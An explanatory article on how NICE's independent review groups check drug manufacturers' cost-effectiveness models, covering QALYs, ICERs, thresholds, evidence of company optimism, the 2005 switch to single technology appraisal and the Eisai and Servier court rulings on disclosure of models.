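# How NICE's review groups critique manufacturers' cost-effectiveness models, and what a similar review of AI risk submissions would need

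## What NICE decides and how a cost-effectiveness model informs it

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body the government set up in 1999, advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to fund. For each new medicine it appraises, NICE considers whether the health that patients gain justifies the cost, given that the NHS could spend the same money on other patients. Clinical trials provide only part of the evidence, and the rest comes from a cost-effectiveness model. This is a set of linked calculations, usually in a spreadsheet, that projects what happens to patients and what the NHS spends on them for years after the trial ends. Because the manufacturer both builds the model and sells the medicine, NICE pays an independent group, mostly academics, to check the model and re-run it with other assumptions before a committee decides.

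### The recommendation and the three parties

Regulations made in 2013 require the bodies that buy care for the NHS to fund any medicine that NICE recommends. NICE's manual (NICE, 2022, updated in March 2026) gives them three months to do so unless there are particular barriers. A committee that doubts the evidence has options short of refusal. It can limit the medicine to some of the patients covered by its licence, recommend it only for use in research, or recommend managed access, which means temporary funding for up to five years while more data are collected. Outright refusals are fairly rare. On its page about the 2026 threshold change, NICE says it approves 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year.

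The company, meaning the manufacturer that holds or expects the licence, supplies the evidence. In a single technology appraisal, the process NICE uses most often, the company must submit an economic evaluation and a systematic review of the clinical and cost evidence. It should disclose every relevant study it knows of, including unpublished ones.

NICE commissions one of several teams of independent experts to act as the review group. The group was officially called the Evidence Review Group until 2022 and is now called the External Assessment Group. It writes a report on the company's submission but makes no decisions. It can advise NICE to ask the company for further analyses, and it can run exploratory analyses itself by changing something in the company's model and recording the new result.

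The committee is a standing panel with members from the NHS, universities, the life sciences industry and the lay public. Two company representatives, usually a health economist and a medical specialist, answer questions in the public part of the meeting. The committee then decides in private, and can accept the company's assumptions, the review group's, or some of each.

### QALYs and the cost of gaining one

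NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count both longer life and better life, so that it can compare a cancer drug with a treatment for arthritis. One QALY is a year in full health, or its equivalent. Economists give each state of health a score called a utility, where 1 is full health and 0 is death, and multiply it by the number of years a patient spends in that state. Four years at a utility of 0.75 make three QALYs.

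Patients describe their own health, preferably on a standard questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and values from a sample of the general public turn those descriptions into utilities. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), written for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, describes NICE's move from a version of the questionnaire with three response levels to one with five. It warns that the switch could restrict access to some medicines, especially those that improve quality of life without extending it. The association has an obvious stake, but the arithmetic behind the concern is sound because a medicine that only improves quality of life gains all its QALYs through the utilities.

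Cost enters through the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER:

ICER = (cost of new treatment − cost of old treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with old treatment)

A medicine that costs £12,000 more per patient than existing care and yields 0.5 more QALYs has an ICER of £24,000 per QALY.

### Why a trial is not enough

If a medicine postpones death, NICE expects both halves of that fraction to be calculated over the patient's lifetime, because a shorter period would miss part of the benefit and part of the cost. Trials seldom last that long, and many end while most participants are still alive. Few measure everything the NHS will spend, and some record an intermediate result, such as tumour growth, which an analyst must then link to survival and quality of life. A model combines the trial results with other evidence and projects costs and outcomes over the patient's lifetime.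 Projecting an outcome beyond the trial's follow-up period is called extrapolation, and it is often the least certain step.

The usual model for cancer medicines has three states: stable disease, progressed disease and death. All patients start in the stable state. At each step of perhaps a week or a month, some move to progressed disease and some die; nobody moves back. To find the share of patients in each state, analysts either estimate the probability of moving between states at each step or use two survival curves, one for patients alive without progression and one for all patients alive. If 60% are alive after a year and 35% are alive without progression, the remaining 25% are in the progressed state. Summing the shares over all the steps gives the average time in each state, and the analyst assigns each state a utility and a yearly cost.

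Invented figures for an average patient, chosen to match the example above, show how the pieces fit:

| | Stable | Progressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years, old treatment | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Years, new treatment | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Utility | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| QALYs, old treatment | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| QALYs, new treatment | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Cost, old treatment | £8,000 | £10,000 | £18,000 |
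| Cost, new treatment | £18,000 | £12,000 | £30,000 |

The new treatment costs £12,000 more and yields 0.5 more QALYs. The NHS also pays £2,000 more for care after progression because patients live longer in that state. These models include the cost of care during the extra survival, and a medicine that mostly adds time in poor health can look like worse value than its survival figures suggest.

Every company's submission must include an analysis that follows NICE's reference case, a common set of methods that lets the committee compare results across diseases. The requirements summarised in NICE's *Economic evaluation* include counting costs to the NHS and publicly funded social care, expressing health in QALYs, and using a period long enough to capture all important differences between the treatments. A company may add analyses that depart from these methods, but it must justify them and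 keep them distinct from the reference case.

The reference case also covers discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are. The manual sets the rate at 3.5% a year for both, so a QALY gained 20 years from now counts as about half a QALY today. This tends to raise the ICER of any medicine whose costs come early and whose benefits come late. The Treasury cut its own general rate to 3% in 2026, but it is less clear what this means for NICE. In *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion York Health Economics Consortium published that November, one of the economists described the basis of NICE's rate as unclear.

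### The threshold

An ICER of £24,000 per QALY can only be judged against a threshold. The NHS has a fixed budget, so money for a new medicine comes out of other care, and nobody in the appraisal will meet most of the patients who lose that care. The threshold is meant to represent the health those patients lose. It is the cost per QALY above which a new treatment would be expected to take more health from other patients than it provides.

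Suppose the NHS gives the medicine in the example to 1,000 patients. It spends an extra £12 million and gains 500 QALYs. If other services produce a QALY for every £20,000, the same money would have bought 600 QALYs, and the health of the population as a whole falls by 100. If other services need £25,000 per QALY, the loss is 480 and the population comes out 20 ahead. Economists call this balance the net health benefit:

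net health benefit = QALYs gained − (extra cost ÷ cost per QALY elsewhere)

Nobody knows the figure for the rest of the NHS exactly. NICE gives its incomplete information about competing programmes as a reason for using a range instead of a single cut-off. For many years the range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and it is now £25,000 to £35,000. Below the range, the committee normally recommends the medicine. Inside it, the committee looks more closely at how certain the ICER is, at benefits that the QALY misses and at effects on health inequalities. Above it, the committee needs an increasingly strong case as the ICER rises.

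The higher range came from the government. It was confirmed on 1 December 2025 and took effect on 1 April 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs*, a study by the consultancy Maple Health Group. In *Medical Treatments*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Ahmed (2026) linked it to commitments in the US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement announced in December 2025. NICE (2026) said in a statement of 16 January that elected governments should decide overall spending and that it needed a direction from the Secretary of State before it could apply the new figures. Ministers amended the regulations in March to give themselves the power to issue such a direction. In the consultation on this change, 40% of written responses raised concerns about political interference, and some respondents wanted any change to the threshold to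 be based on evidence, according to the government's response, *Changes to NICE regulations*.

The critics had a point, because a threshold that stands for health forgone should change when evidence about the rest of the NHS changes, and a trade deal is not evidence of that kind. If other services do produce QALYs for less than £25,000 each, the new range allows NICE to recommend medicines that lower total health. The government argued for the change on other grounds, namely patients' access to new medicines and support for the life sciences industry. NICE expects to make three to five more recommendations a year as a result. The new range applies to appraisals already under way, but NICE will not reopen old refusals because of it.

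The test is looser for medicines that treat severe diseases. The committee can multiply the QALYs gained by 1.2 if patients on current care lose at least 85% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, or at least 12 QALYs, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 95% or 18 QALYs. With a weight of 1.2, the example's 0.5 QALYs become 0.6 and its ICER drops to £20,000. To decide which weight applies, the committee needs an estimate of how patients fare on current treatment, so the modelling of that treatment matters here too.

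### What the headline figure hides

A recommendation obliges the NHS to pay for the medicine, so the company wants an ICER comfortably below the threshold. A larger QALY gain in the model also lets the company charge more. At a threshold of £25,000, a medicine that yields 0.5 more QALYs can add up to £12,500 to the cost of a patient's care before its ICER exceeds the threshold. Every further 0.1 QALY is worth another £2,500 per patient in price, or £5 million over 2,000 patients. A slightly higher utility in one cell of the spreadsheet may be enough to add that 0.1.

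The company's analysts can do all this in good faith, because trial data are often compatible with several values for the same input and they have to choose one. But the committee cannot tell from the final ratio which choices they made. The table gives an ICER of £24,000. If the utility of stable disease is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the gain shrinks to 0.45 QALYs and the ICER rises to about £26,700. Suppose doctors also keep patients on the new drug for an average of three months after the cancer progresses, at the same £12,000 a year, which the original figures left out. The extra cost then becomes £15,000 and the ICER about £33,300. These two changes move the medicine from below the range to near the top of it, and a reasonable person might defend either set of assumptions.

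For this reason the threshold applies to what NICE calls the most plausible ICER, and the committee decides which ICER that is. The committee can refuse a medicine even if that ICER is below £25,000, provided it explains its doubts about the model's inputs or the certainty of the result. The company has to show how its result changes under alternative assumptions, but it also chooses which alternatives to show first. Someone without a stake in the answer therefore has to find the inputs that most affect the result and rerun the model with different values for them.

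## 1999 to 2005, when university groups built their own models

For each appraisal, NICE at first commissioned a university team, called the assessment group, to build its own model of the medicine rather than just re-run the company's. The committee then weighed the two models against each other.

The company submitted evidence and usually a model, and professional bodies and patient groups also submitted evidence. Where several companies made competing medicines, each could submit its own model. The assessment group, which NICE commissioned through the NHS's research and development programme, searched systematically for trials and cost studies. It combined these with evidence from the companies' submissions and calculated its own ICER if it could. An analyst at NICE summarised everything in an overview for the committee.

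This took a lot of labour for one decision, because two teams went through much the same trials and built separate models, one of them with public research money. It was also slow. When NICE introduced the single technology appraisal in 2005, it presented the change as a way to issue guidance faster. NICE kept the older process alongside the new one, and its *Guide to the multiple technology appraisal process* (2009) set out the rules for it.

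### Whose ICERs were lower

The two-model process produced two estimates of the same quantity, one from the company selling the medicine and one from an assessment group with no medicine to sell. In *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness*, Miners, Garau and colleagues (2005) reviewed NICE's first 62 appraisals and found 27 in which they could compare a company's ICER with an assessment group's. These yielded 54 pairs, because some appraisals contained several ICERs, for instance when the medicine had more than one rival. The researchers also ran the comparison with only one pair from each appraisal, so that appraisals with many ICERs would not count more than others.

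| | Company's ICER lower | Same | Company's ICER higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 54 pairs | 25 | 29 | 0 |
| One pair per appraisal (27) | 21 | 2 | 4 |

Both rows show the same tendency, but they cannot both be plain comparisons of the same figures. If the company's ICER was never the higher one in 54 pairs, it could not have been higher in four of any 27 drawn from them. Two teams with separate spreadsheets also would not arrive at an identical ICER 29 times. The abstract gives both counts but not the rule for calling two ICERs "the same". The 54-pair count probably treated ICERs as the same when they were close or fell in the same band, while the other count probably counted almost any difference.

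The P values fit that reading. A P value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if neither side tended to have the lower ICER. For 21 against 4, a simple calculation gives a little under 0.001, which matches the P < 0.001 that Miners and colleagues report. For 25 against 0, it gives about one in 17 million, but they report only P < 0.01, which suggests they used a different, more cautious test. The count with one pair per appraisal is easier to interpret, and it shows a lower ICER for the company in 21 of 27 cases (78%).

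### Where the gap lay

An ICER is calculated from the cost and health benefit of the new treatment and of the comparator, the existing treatment it would replace. A company can reach a lower ICER through any of these four quantities. In *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007) tried to find out which of them were responsible for the lower ICERs, using the first 82 appraisals. These include the 62 that Miners and colleagues had examined, so the study looks further into the earlier finding but does not independently confirm it.

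They could use only 32 of the 82. In 24 of the others, the company had produced an ICER but the assessment group had not, so NICE had no second estimate for more than a quarter of its early appraisals. In eight there was no company or the company had produced no ICER, and in one neither side had produced one. They excluded eight more because the two sides measured health in different units, and nine because some of the four ingredients were missing. Three of the remaining 32 assumed that the treatments worked equally well and compared only their costs, which left 29 for comparing benefits.

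For each appraisal the authors averaged each ingredient across the comparisons it contained, then recorded only which side's figure was higher. They could not sensibly pool the sizes of the differences, because a £500 gap matters more for a cheap tablet than for a cancer drug. Counting directions instead allows a sign test. If neither side tended to give higher figures, the company's would be higher about half the time, like heads in a series of coin tosses. Eight or fewer heads in 32 tosses happens about four times in a thousand, so a count of 8 in 32 is hard to put down to luck. This method counts a trivial difference the same as a huge one, so the results don't show how large the gap was.

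| | Company's figure higher | P value |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the new treatment over the comparator | 8 of 32 | 0.004 |
| Extra benefit of the new treatment over the comparator | 21 of 29 | 0.012 |
| Cost of the new treatment | 9 of 32 | 0.010 |
| Cost of the comparator | 14 of 32 | 0.298 |
| Benefit of the new treatment | 13 of 29 | 0.355 |
| Benefit of the comparator | 7 of 29 | 0.004 |

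In 15 of the 29 appraisals the company had both the lower extra cost and the higher extra benefit. The reverse happened in two.

The bottom two rows are surprising because companies generally credited their own medicines with no more health than the assessment groups did. They instead assumed that patients on existing treatment would do worse, which also increased the estimated gain. They also estimated a lower cost for treatment with their own product. In the previous section's invented example, the ICER was £24,000. If an assessment group agrees about the new treatment's 1.8 QALYs but credits the old one with 1.4 instead of 1.3 and puts the cost of the new one at £32,000 instead of £30,000, the extra cost rises from £12,000 to £14,000, the gain falls from 0.5 QALYs to 0.4 and the ICER becomes £35,000.

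The P values are one-sided, so each counts only imbalances in the direction observed. All four notable ones stay below the usual cut-off of 0.05 even when doubled, which is the stricter convention. But with six tests on the same data, one or more may look notable by chance. A standard correction for this lowers the cut-off to about 0.008. The extra cost and the comparator's benefit pass, but the cost of the company's own product does not.

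### The scaling problem

An assessment group's ICER can match the company's even when all the costs and QALYs behind it differ. If the group models sicker patients than the company does, or follows them for longer, all of its costs and benefits may be larger. If every figure in the example were 1.5 times as large, the new treatment would cost £45,000 for 2.7 QALYs and its comparator £27,000 for 1.95. The extra £18,000 would buy 0.75 QALYs, so the ICER would still be £24,000. A count of which side's figures were higher would record four differences, though together they leave the ICER unchanged.

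Chauhan and colleagues tested for scaling by checking whether the side with the higher cost usually had the higher benefit too, as it should if scale explained the differences. This was true of the extra cost and extra benefit in 12 of 29 appraisals, and of the comparator in 14 of 29, so neither shows any sign of scaling. It was true of the new treatment in 20 of 29 (P = 0.031). They argued that this was weak evidence after allowing for multiple tests, but they did not rule out scaling.

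Their text places this possible scaling effect in the comparator, but their tables place it in the new treatment, and the totals agree with the tables. In 21 of the 29 appraisals the company estimated a lower cost for its own product than the assessment group did, and in 14 of those 21 it also estimated less benefit. Some of the apparent underestimate of cost may therefore come from assessment groups modelling longer or more intensive treatment. The finding about the comparator's benefit is firmer because it doesn't have this problem.

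Companies' choice of time period did not explain the difference in results. A model that follows patients for longer can make a medicine whose costs come early look more cost-effective, but among 30 appraisals with usable data, the company's period was longer in 12, the assessment group's in nine, and the two were equal in nine.

### Which side was wrong

A trade newsletter reported the 2005 results under the headline *ICER estimates submitted to UK NICE suggestive of funding bias?* (2005). The suspicion was reasonable because companies benefit from a low ICER, and a similar pattern had appeared outside NICE. The BMJ article *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* cites a systematic review that found industry-funded studies more than twice as likely as others to report a cost below $20,000 per QALY.

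Published studies are a weak basis for that charge, because they cover different medicines. Companies may pay mainly for studies of products they already expect to be good value, which would make their results look better even if every analyst were scrupulous. NICE's paired models avoid this problem because both sides assessed the same medicine at the same time, often from the same trials, and the gap was still there.

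Both studies compared the two sides' models only with each other, not with what later happened to patients or to NHS spending, so they cannot show which side caused the gap. Suppose the company's ICER is £24,000 and the assessment group's is £35,000. If the true ICER is £25,000, the assessment group was far too pessimistic. If it is £34,000, the company was far too optimistic, and if it is £30,000, both were wrong by a similar margin. Only outcomes observed afterwards could distinguish these cases, and such checks came much later.

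Assessment groups could be inaccurate even though they had no medicine to sell. Like the companies, they had to choose among defensible values, and a team that expects more blame for leniency than for caution may keep choosing the cautious one. Ten such choices, each reasonable by itself, can produce an ICER well above the most plausible one. A company that takes the favourable value each time can likewise end up with an ICER that is too low. The company may also know more about how its product works and how doctors will use it.

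The results on the comparator are evidence against crude exaggeration by companies, since companies that inflated their own medicines' benefits would have given the higher figure more often than 13 times in 29. Companies may still have chosen pessimistic estimates of existing care, or the assessment groups may have been too optimistic about it. This disagreement should be easier to settle than most, because patients already receive the comparator and their records can show how they fare, whereas few people have yet taken the new medicine.

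Company optimism probably explains some of the gap, given the commercial incentives, but neither study shows how much. A committee that adopted the assessment group's ICER would have been assuming that the group was right. Taking the midpoint would have been no safer, because it is correct only if both sides err by the same amount in opposite directions. Chauhan, Miners and Fischer did not accuse either side, and they had connections to both. Chauhan worked at the Office of Health Economics, which is partly funded by the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. Miners had worked at NICE and sat on its appraisal committee, and NICE funded Fischer's post.

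### Why nobody could trace the gap to single inputs

Miners and colleagues concluded that the committee had to decide which evaluations, "or parts of evaluations", deserved more credence. To do that, it needed to know which inputs made the two ICERs differ. Chauhan and colleagues originally planned to identify these inputs too, by comparing values such as drug prices and the relative risk of a disease getting worse. Although they had the submissions, the assessment reports, NICE's overviews and electronic versions of the models, they gave up on every input except the length of time the models covered.

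Poor reporting was part of the trouble. It was not always clear which assumptions a team regarded as its base case, so the authors often had to use their own judgement. They chose to keep the differences small, so the gap they found is more likely to be too narrow than too wide.

The two models of a medicine often had quite different structures, a deeper obstacle that better reporting would not have removed. If a company uses the usual three-state cancer model and the assessment group instead follows the number of relapses each patient has, the company's utility for stable disease has no counterpart in the group's model. Nobody can substitute it there to see how much of the gap between the two models' results disappears, and a committee that prefers the company's utilities but the assessment group's survival estimates has no spreadsheet that combines them.

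A university group that built its own model did not inherit the company's choice of structure and could expose a flaw in it. But the committee had to justify its preference for one set of results to companies, patients and the NHS, and it could seldom show them which assumption had caused the results to differ. Chauhan and colleagues saw a possible benefit in the single technology appraisal, because the committee would no longer have to compare models that were often incomparable. They advised the reviewers to look first at the cost of the company's product and the benefit credited to the comparator. With only one model, a reviewer could change either of those and see the new ICER.

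## 2005 to 2009, when reviewing the company's model replaced building a second one

NICE launched the single technology appraisal in November 2005 under pressure for faster guidance, and the ease of testing a single model was a side benefit. Under the old process an appraisal took 15 to 18 months, according to the industry's trade association, the ABPI, and choosing the topic could take another 18. Local NHS bodies often put off paying for a drug until NICE had ruled on it, a delay common enough to be called "NICE blight". In 2005 there was also a public campaign for Roche's drug Herceptin in early breast cancer, for which it was not yet licensed. The row did much to bring about the new process, according to Pharmafile's *Pharma's evolving relationship with NICE*. PharmaTimes' *Fast track review system introduced by NICE* reported that Herceptin and four other cancer drugs were among the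 first to go through the new process.

### What NICE gained and gave up

NICE hoped the change would let it issue guidance 6 to 15 months earlier. The change also moved work from academic groups to industry, according to *NICE and Fair?*, a study of NICE's appraisal policy from 1999 to 2018. A review group had about eight weeks to criticise a company's submission, whereas an assessment group had needed about 24 weeks to produce its own assessment.

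The committee no longer received a second ICER or an independent search for the evidence. Wailoo and Pickstone (2008), in *A Review of the NICE Single Technology Appraisal Process*, followed ten early appraisals and interviewed committee members, reviewers, companies and patients. One committee member described the appraisal of omalizumab, an asthma drug, in which the review group's changes raised the company's ICER from about £23,000 to more than £30,000. The member suspected that an independent model would have put it at £50,000 to £60,000, too high for even a sympathetic committee to accept. Nobody built that model, so the guess can't be tested, but it is plausible because a group that starts from the company's spreadsheet keeps every choice it has no time to question.

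The new process was also slower than planned. NICE's guide allowed 32 weeks from the request for a submission if there was no consultation on draft guidance, and 39 weeks if there was. The five appraisals with published guidance took 38 to 40 weeks without consultation and 46 to 48 weeks with it. Reviewers told Wailoo and Pickstone that much of the delay under the old process came before and after the assessment group's work, while topics waited for ministers to approve them and for NICE to schedule them. Carroll, Kaltenthaler and colleagues likewise wrote in *A thematic analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of manufacturers' submissions* (2011) that the older process did not always take substantially longer. They all worked in or alongside the university groups that had lost the more interesting job of building models, so they were not neutral. If they were right, though, dropping the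 second model saved about 16 weeks, and NICE could have looked elsewhere for the rest of the time it wanted to save.

### Who has to prove the case

The health economists Martin Buxton and Ron Akehurst argued in 2006 that when the company supplies the only full model, the company should bear the consequences if the evidence in it is missing or poor. If the committee suspects that a medicine is good value for some group of patients but the company has not shown it, they thought the committee should refuse. Wailoo and Pickstone used this view as a standard.

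There is a good case for this rule. The company holds the trial data, so it can fill a gap more cheaply than anyone else, and it earns money from a recommendation. If the committee gave the company the benefit of the doubt, the company would have a reason to leave the gap open. Some commentators feared from the start that companies would hold back usable submissions as a tactic. The drawback is that patients may lose a worthwhile medicine because the company's analysts did poor work.

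Committee members expected more refusals under the new process, but by January 2008 all the final guidance from the appraisals that Wailoo and Pickstone followed recommended the medicine for at least some patients. Two of these recommendations show how the committee handled gaps in the evidence. For omalizumab, the committee was not convinced by the case for the high-risk patients in the company's submission, but recommended the drug for a still higher-risk group, for which it had no data and no ICER. For natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, the company reported an ICER of £32,000 and argued for a threshold of £36,000. The review group found some problems that would raise the ICER and others that would lower it, and nobody calculated the net effect. The Scottish and Canadian agencies rejected both drugs. Those agencies have different remits, and two cases are not many, but in both the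 committee decided in the company's favour despite the gaps.

A decision by NICE's appeal panel on bortezomib, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, made the rule harder to apply. Committee members understood that they could no longer just call a company's ICER too optimistic and had to state what they thought the right figure was. In practice only the review group could work that out, but its contract was for a critique rather than a new estimate.

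### From submission to guidance

The order of the steps has changed little since 2006. NICE first settles the scope, which sets out the patients, the treatment and the comparators. The company then has eight weeks to fill in NICE's template and submit an executable model. NICE accepts models in four standard software packages and requires full access to the programming code, according to a consultation draft of *Developing the guidance*, the chapter of its manual on process. The choice of software affects what reviewers can do. The company that made abatacept, an arthritis drug, built its model in R, a programming language NICE did not then recommend. The review group worked from an Excel version that the company also supplied. That version could not run a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

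The review group and a NICE analyst check whether the submission is complete and answers the question in the scope. Under the draft rules, NICE sends the company a clarification letter within 21 days, with questions and requests for further analyses, and the company has 14 days to reply. The letter is the group's main way to get what the company left out, but it works only if the company cooperates. In Roche's submission on rituximab for a type of lymphoma, the extra material arrived late, and the data were too incomplete for the same random-input test.

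The group usually has about eight weeks, including the wait for the company's answers. It assesses the clinical evidence, tests the model, consults its own clinical experts and writes its report, often with exploratory analyses. NICE now sends the report to the company to check for factual errors. In the early years companies did not see it before the first committee meeting, and those that Wailoo and Pickstone interviewed complained that they had no chance to correct misunderstandings. NICE can also hold a "technical engagement" when it seems likely to settle an important point. Companies, patient groups and clinicians then have 28 days to comment on the report before the committee meets.

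The committee then meets and makes a recommendation. Under the 2006 rules, NICE could go straight to final guidance if the committee recommended the medicine for everyone covered by the licence. Otherwise NICE published draft guidance for consultation, and the committee met again to consider the comments. Companies and patient groups could appeal before the guidance became final. Draft guidance, consultation and appeals all remain, although the draft rules would let the committee decide some low-risk cases outside a formal meeting.

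NICE can also stop an appraisal if the company sends nothing, or if the submission is still inadequate after every reasonable request for clarification. It then tells the NHS that it cannot make a recommendation. This power comes closest to the rule that Buxton and Akehurst wanted, but it applies only when the committee has too little to make any decision.

### Who the reviewers are and who pays them

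The early review groups came from universities in Sheffield, Liverpool, Southampton, York and Newcastle, and from the Peninsula Technology Assessment Group in south-west England. Some also built models as assessment groups.

In the early years the contracts were arranged through the NHS's research programme. Public research money still supports standing groups of experts who work for NICE, according to a notice on Contracts Finder, the government's procurement site. NICE also commissions groups itself, and for 2025 to 2027 it invited bids from multidisciplinary teams, including consortia. The company pays NICE a fee for the appraisal, but NICE assigns the reviewer.

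Authors declare their competing interests in the published reports, but these declarations cover financial ties to companies better than they cover a group's relationship with NICE. Wailoo and Pickstone found that some groups treated NICE much like a consultancy client and supplied whatever it needed, while others held it to the terms of the contract. Goodwill and professional pride accounted for much of the extra analysis. Reviewers described the work as stressful and underpaid for the hours it took. It required senior staff and produced few papers, which was a problem for academics who needed publications for promotion.

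Reviewers see the confidential evidence as well as the public part. The current version of NICE's *Developing the guidance* allows a company to keep commercially sensitive figures, and clinical data it does not intend to publish, out of the public documents, but not study methods, expert opinion or results awaiting publication. The company has to justify each omission and usually has to describe in words what the missing data show. NICE tells the review group about secret discounts on other companies' medicines but does not tell the company under appraisal. The group therefore publishes its analyses at list prices and gives the committee a confidential appendix with analyses at the discounted prices.

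### How far the reviews differed

NICE's guide asked for a "review" without saying where that ended and re-analysis began, so, as one committee member put it, some reports came close to a full independent assessment and others only criticised. Bristol Myers Squibb, which made abatacept, complained that its review group had exceeded its remit and that nobody outside the group had checked the additional analyses. How far a group could go also depended on the quality of the submission, because it could not sensibly correct a model with a faulty structure.

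Review groups produced their own ICERs in seven of the nine appraisals that had a submission, and in six of the seven theirs was higher than the company's. The exception was the stop-smoking drug varenicline, which both sides found saved money and improved health. The company also had the lower ICER in 21 of 27 early appraisals, but the later figures are less independent because the reviewers started from the company's model and their job was to look for its weak points.

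The NHS's research programme later paid for a mapping study of the appraisals from September 2006 to October 2009, partly to help design a better template for submissions and reviews. For that study, Carroll and colleagues read the first 30 review reports and sorted the strengths and weaknesses that each group had recorded. They found no criteria that the groups had agreed in advance. The reviewers seemed to combine standard academic checklists with the short headings in NICE's template, and to adapt both to each medicine.

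| Fault in the company's submission | Reports recording it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Left out a comparator named in the scope, or used one outside it | 13 |
| Weak searching, screening or quality checks in the clinical review | 11 |
| Inadequate account of the model's inputs or assumptions | 11 |
| Calculation errors in the model | 3 |
| No systematic review at all | 2 |

The count for comparators fits the earlier finding that companies and assessment groups differed most over how patients fared on existing treatment. The lower counts are harder to interpret. Three groups reported calculation errors, but without a shared checklist it is unclear whether the other 27 models had no such errors or whether some groups looked less closely. The researchers came from Sheffield and Liverpool, two of the universities whose reports they read, and they anonymised the reports.

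### A company asks to run NICE's model

In the single technology appraisal, the company must let the review group run its model. The case that made executable models a requirement of fairness arose under the older process, when a company wanted to run a publicly funded model.

In 2004 an assessment group in Southampton modelled donepezil, which Eisai sold as Aricept, and similar drugs for Alzheimer's disease. The High Court's chronology in *Eisai Ltd. v The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (Nice)* (2007) shows how far the result depended on assumptions. The first estimate for donepezil was about £94,000 per QALY. It fell to about £54,000 when the committee asked for assumptions more favourable to the drugs. Further favourable changes, and limiting treatment to patients with moderately severe disease, brought it down to between £31,000 and £38,000. In November 2006 NICE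 recommended the drugs only for those patients, although its earlier guidance had also covered mild disease.

Eisai could look at the spreadsheet but could not repeat this exercise. It passed up NICE's first offer of a read-only copy in September 2004 and asked for one in February 2005. On 28 February, a week after NICE had sent out draft guidance against any use of the drugs, Eisai asked for an executable copy. NICE refused because its policy was to release only read-only copies. Eisai appealed to NICE's own panel, lost, and went to court. BioCentury's *U.K. court favors Eisai in AD ruling* (2008) reported that the High Court found for NICE on five of six claims in August 2007. Eisai lost on procedural fairness and won only on discrimination.

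The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on fairness on 1 May 2008. English law requires a public body that consults people to give them enough information to respond intelligently. The judges held that the model was central to the decision and that Eisai might have valid criticisms of it. Eisai could make those criticisms only if it could run the model, according to the Legal Action Group's casebook account, *R (Eisai Ltd) v NICE*. Someone with a read-only copy can see a questionable assumption in a formula, but not whether changing it would add £500 or £20,000 to the ICER.

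Casemine, a legal database, summarises NICE's objections and the court's answers in *Eisai Ltd v. National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE)*. NICE argued that checking the model was its own responsibility and that consultees needed only to understand it. The court replied that consultees were entitled to test the model's reliability for themselves. NICE also said it owed the university a duty of confidentiality, but the judges found no such duty in the contract. The Secretary of State had commissioned and paid for the model, and the read-only copy already showed the formulas and data.

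NICE's strongest practical argument was that releasing executable models would add work and two or three months to an appraisal. Eisai also stood to gain from delay, because the earlier, more generous guidance stayed in force until NICE replaced it. The judges accepted that the concern was serious but gave it little weight, because the appraisal had already run for almost three years and NICE could set deadlines and conditions for using the model.

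The court ordered NICE to release the executable model to every consultee, not just Eisai, and to give them 42 days to examine it and comment. NICE also had to pay the costs of the appeal and 60% of Eisai's original costs, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling* (2008). The judges left the guidance in force but required the committee to reconsider it in light of the comments. The House of Lords, then the highest court, refused to hear an appeal, and NICE accepted that it must release executable models on request, as Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reported. NICE kept the restriction on patients with mild disease until 2011, when it recommended the drugs for them after a new appraisal.

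### When someone else owns the data

The Eisai ruling did not settle what NICE should do if the confidential information really did belong to someone else. That question reached the High Court in January 2009. Servier, which made the osteoporosis drug strontium ranelate, had asked for the model behind NICE's restrictive guidance and had not received even a read-only copy. The committee members had not seen the model either.

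An assessment group in Sheffield had built the model around equations that predict a woman's risk of fracture from her age, bone density, smoking and other factors. The equations belonged to John Kanis, an osteoporosis specialist, who had not published them. He had given them to the group's leader, Matthew Stevenson, under a signed promise of confidentiality that neither man could later find. Stevenson could not just blank out the equations, because a reader could have worked them out from the results in the spreadsheet's other cells.

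In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), Servier argued in the High Court that the Eisai ruling obliged NICE to disclose its model in every case. Mr Justice Holman disagreed. NICE's chairman, Michael Rawlins, had explained that little published evidence exists on a new medicine, so if NICE refused confidential data, its appraisals would rest on a fraction of what is known. If it accepted the data and then broke its promise of secrecy, no one would trust it with data again. Holman accepted both points but held that fairness normally requires NICE to disclose the full executable model and the data in it, and that NICE should not normally promise secrecy. It may do so exceptionally, if the material is important enough to the quality of the appraisal and NICE has tried hard enough to get permission to disclose it. The promise should be as narrow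 as possible.

Holman assumed, without deciding, that NICE had met these conditions when it accepted the equations. He then turned to what happened afterwards, because NICE also has a continuing duty to take all reasonable steps to obtain the owner's permission. He drew this duty partly from the Eisai ruling, in which the Court of Appeal had remarked that NICE never pressed the university for its consent.

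NICE had written to Kanis in January 2008. He replied that he would in principle make the equations available, and offered to meet NICE's chief executive, Andrew Dillon, to discuss terms. Relations were already strained because NICE had removed Kanis from a guideline panel in 2006 over conflicts of interest that he had declared at the outset. An official suggested to Dillon that NICE could either offer a meeting, or repeat the request so that it had formally done its duty and leave the matter there. Dillon had a colleague telephone Kanis, who said he preferred to speak to Dillon. Dillon then sent a letter that never arrived, and NICE did nothing more for over seven weeks. A few terse emails in May ended the exchange.

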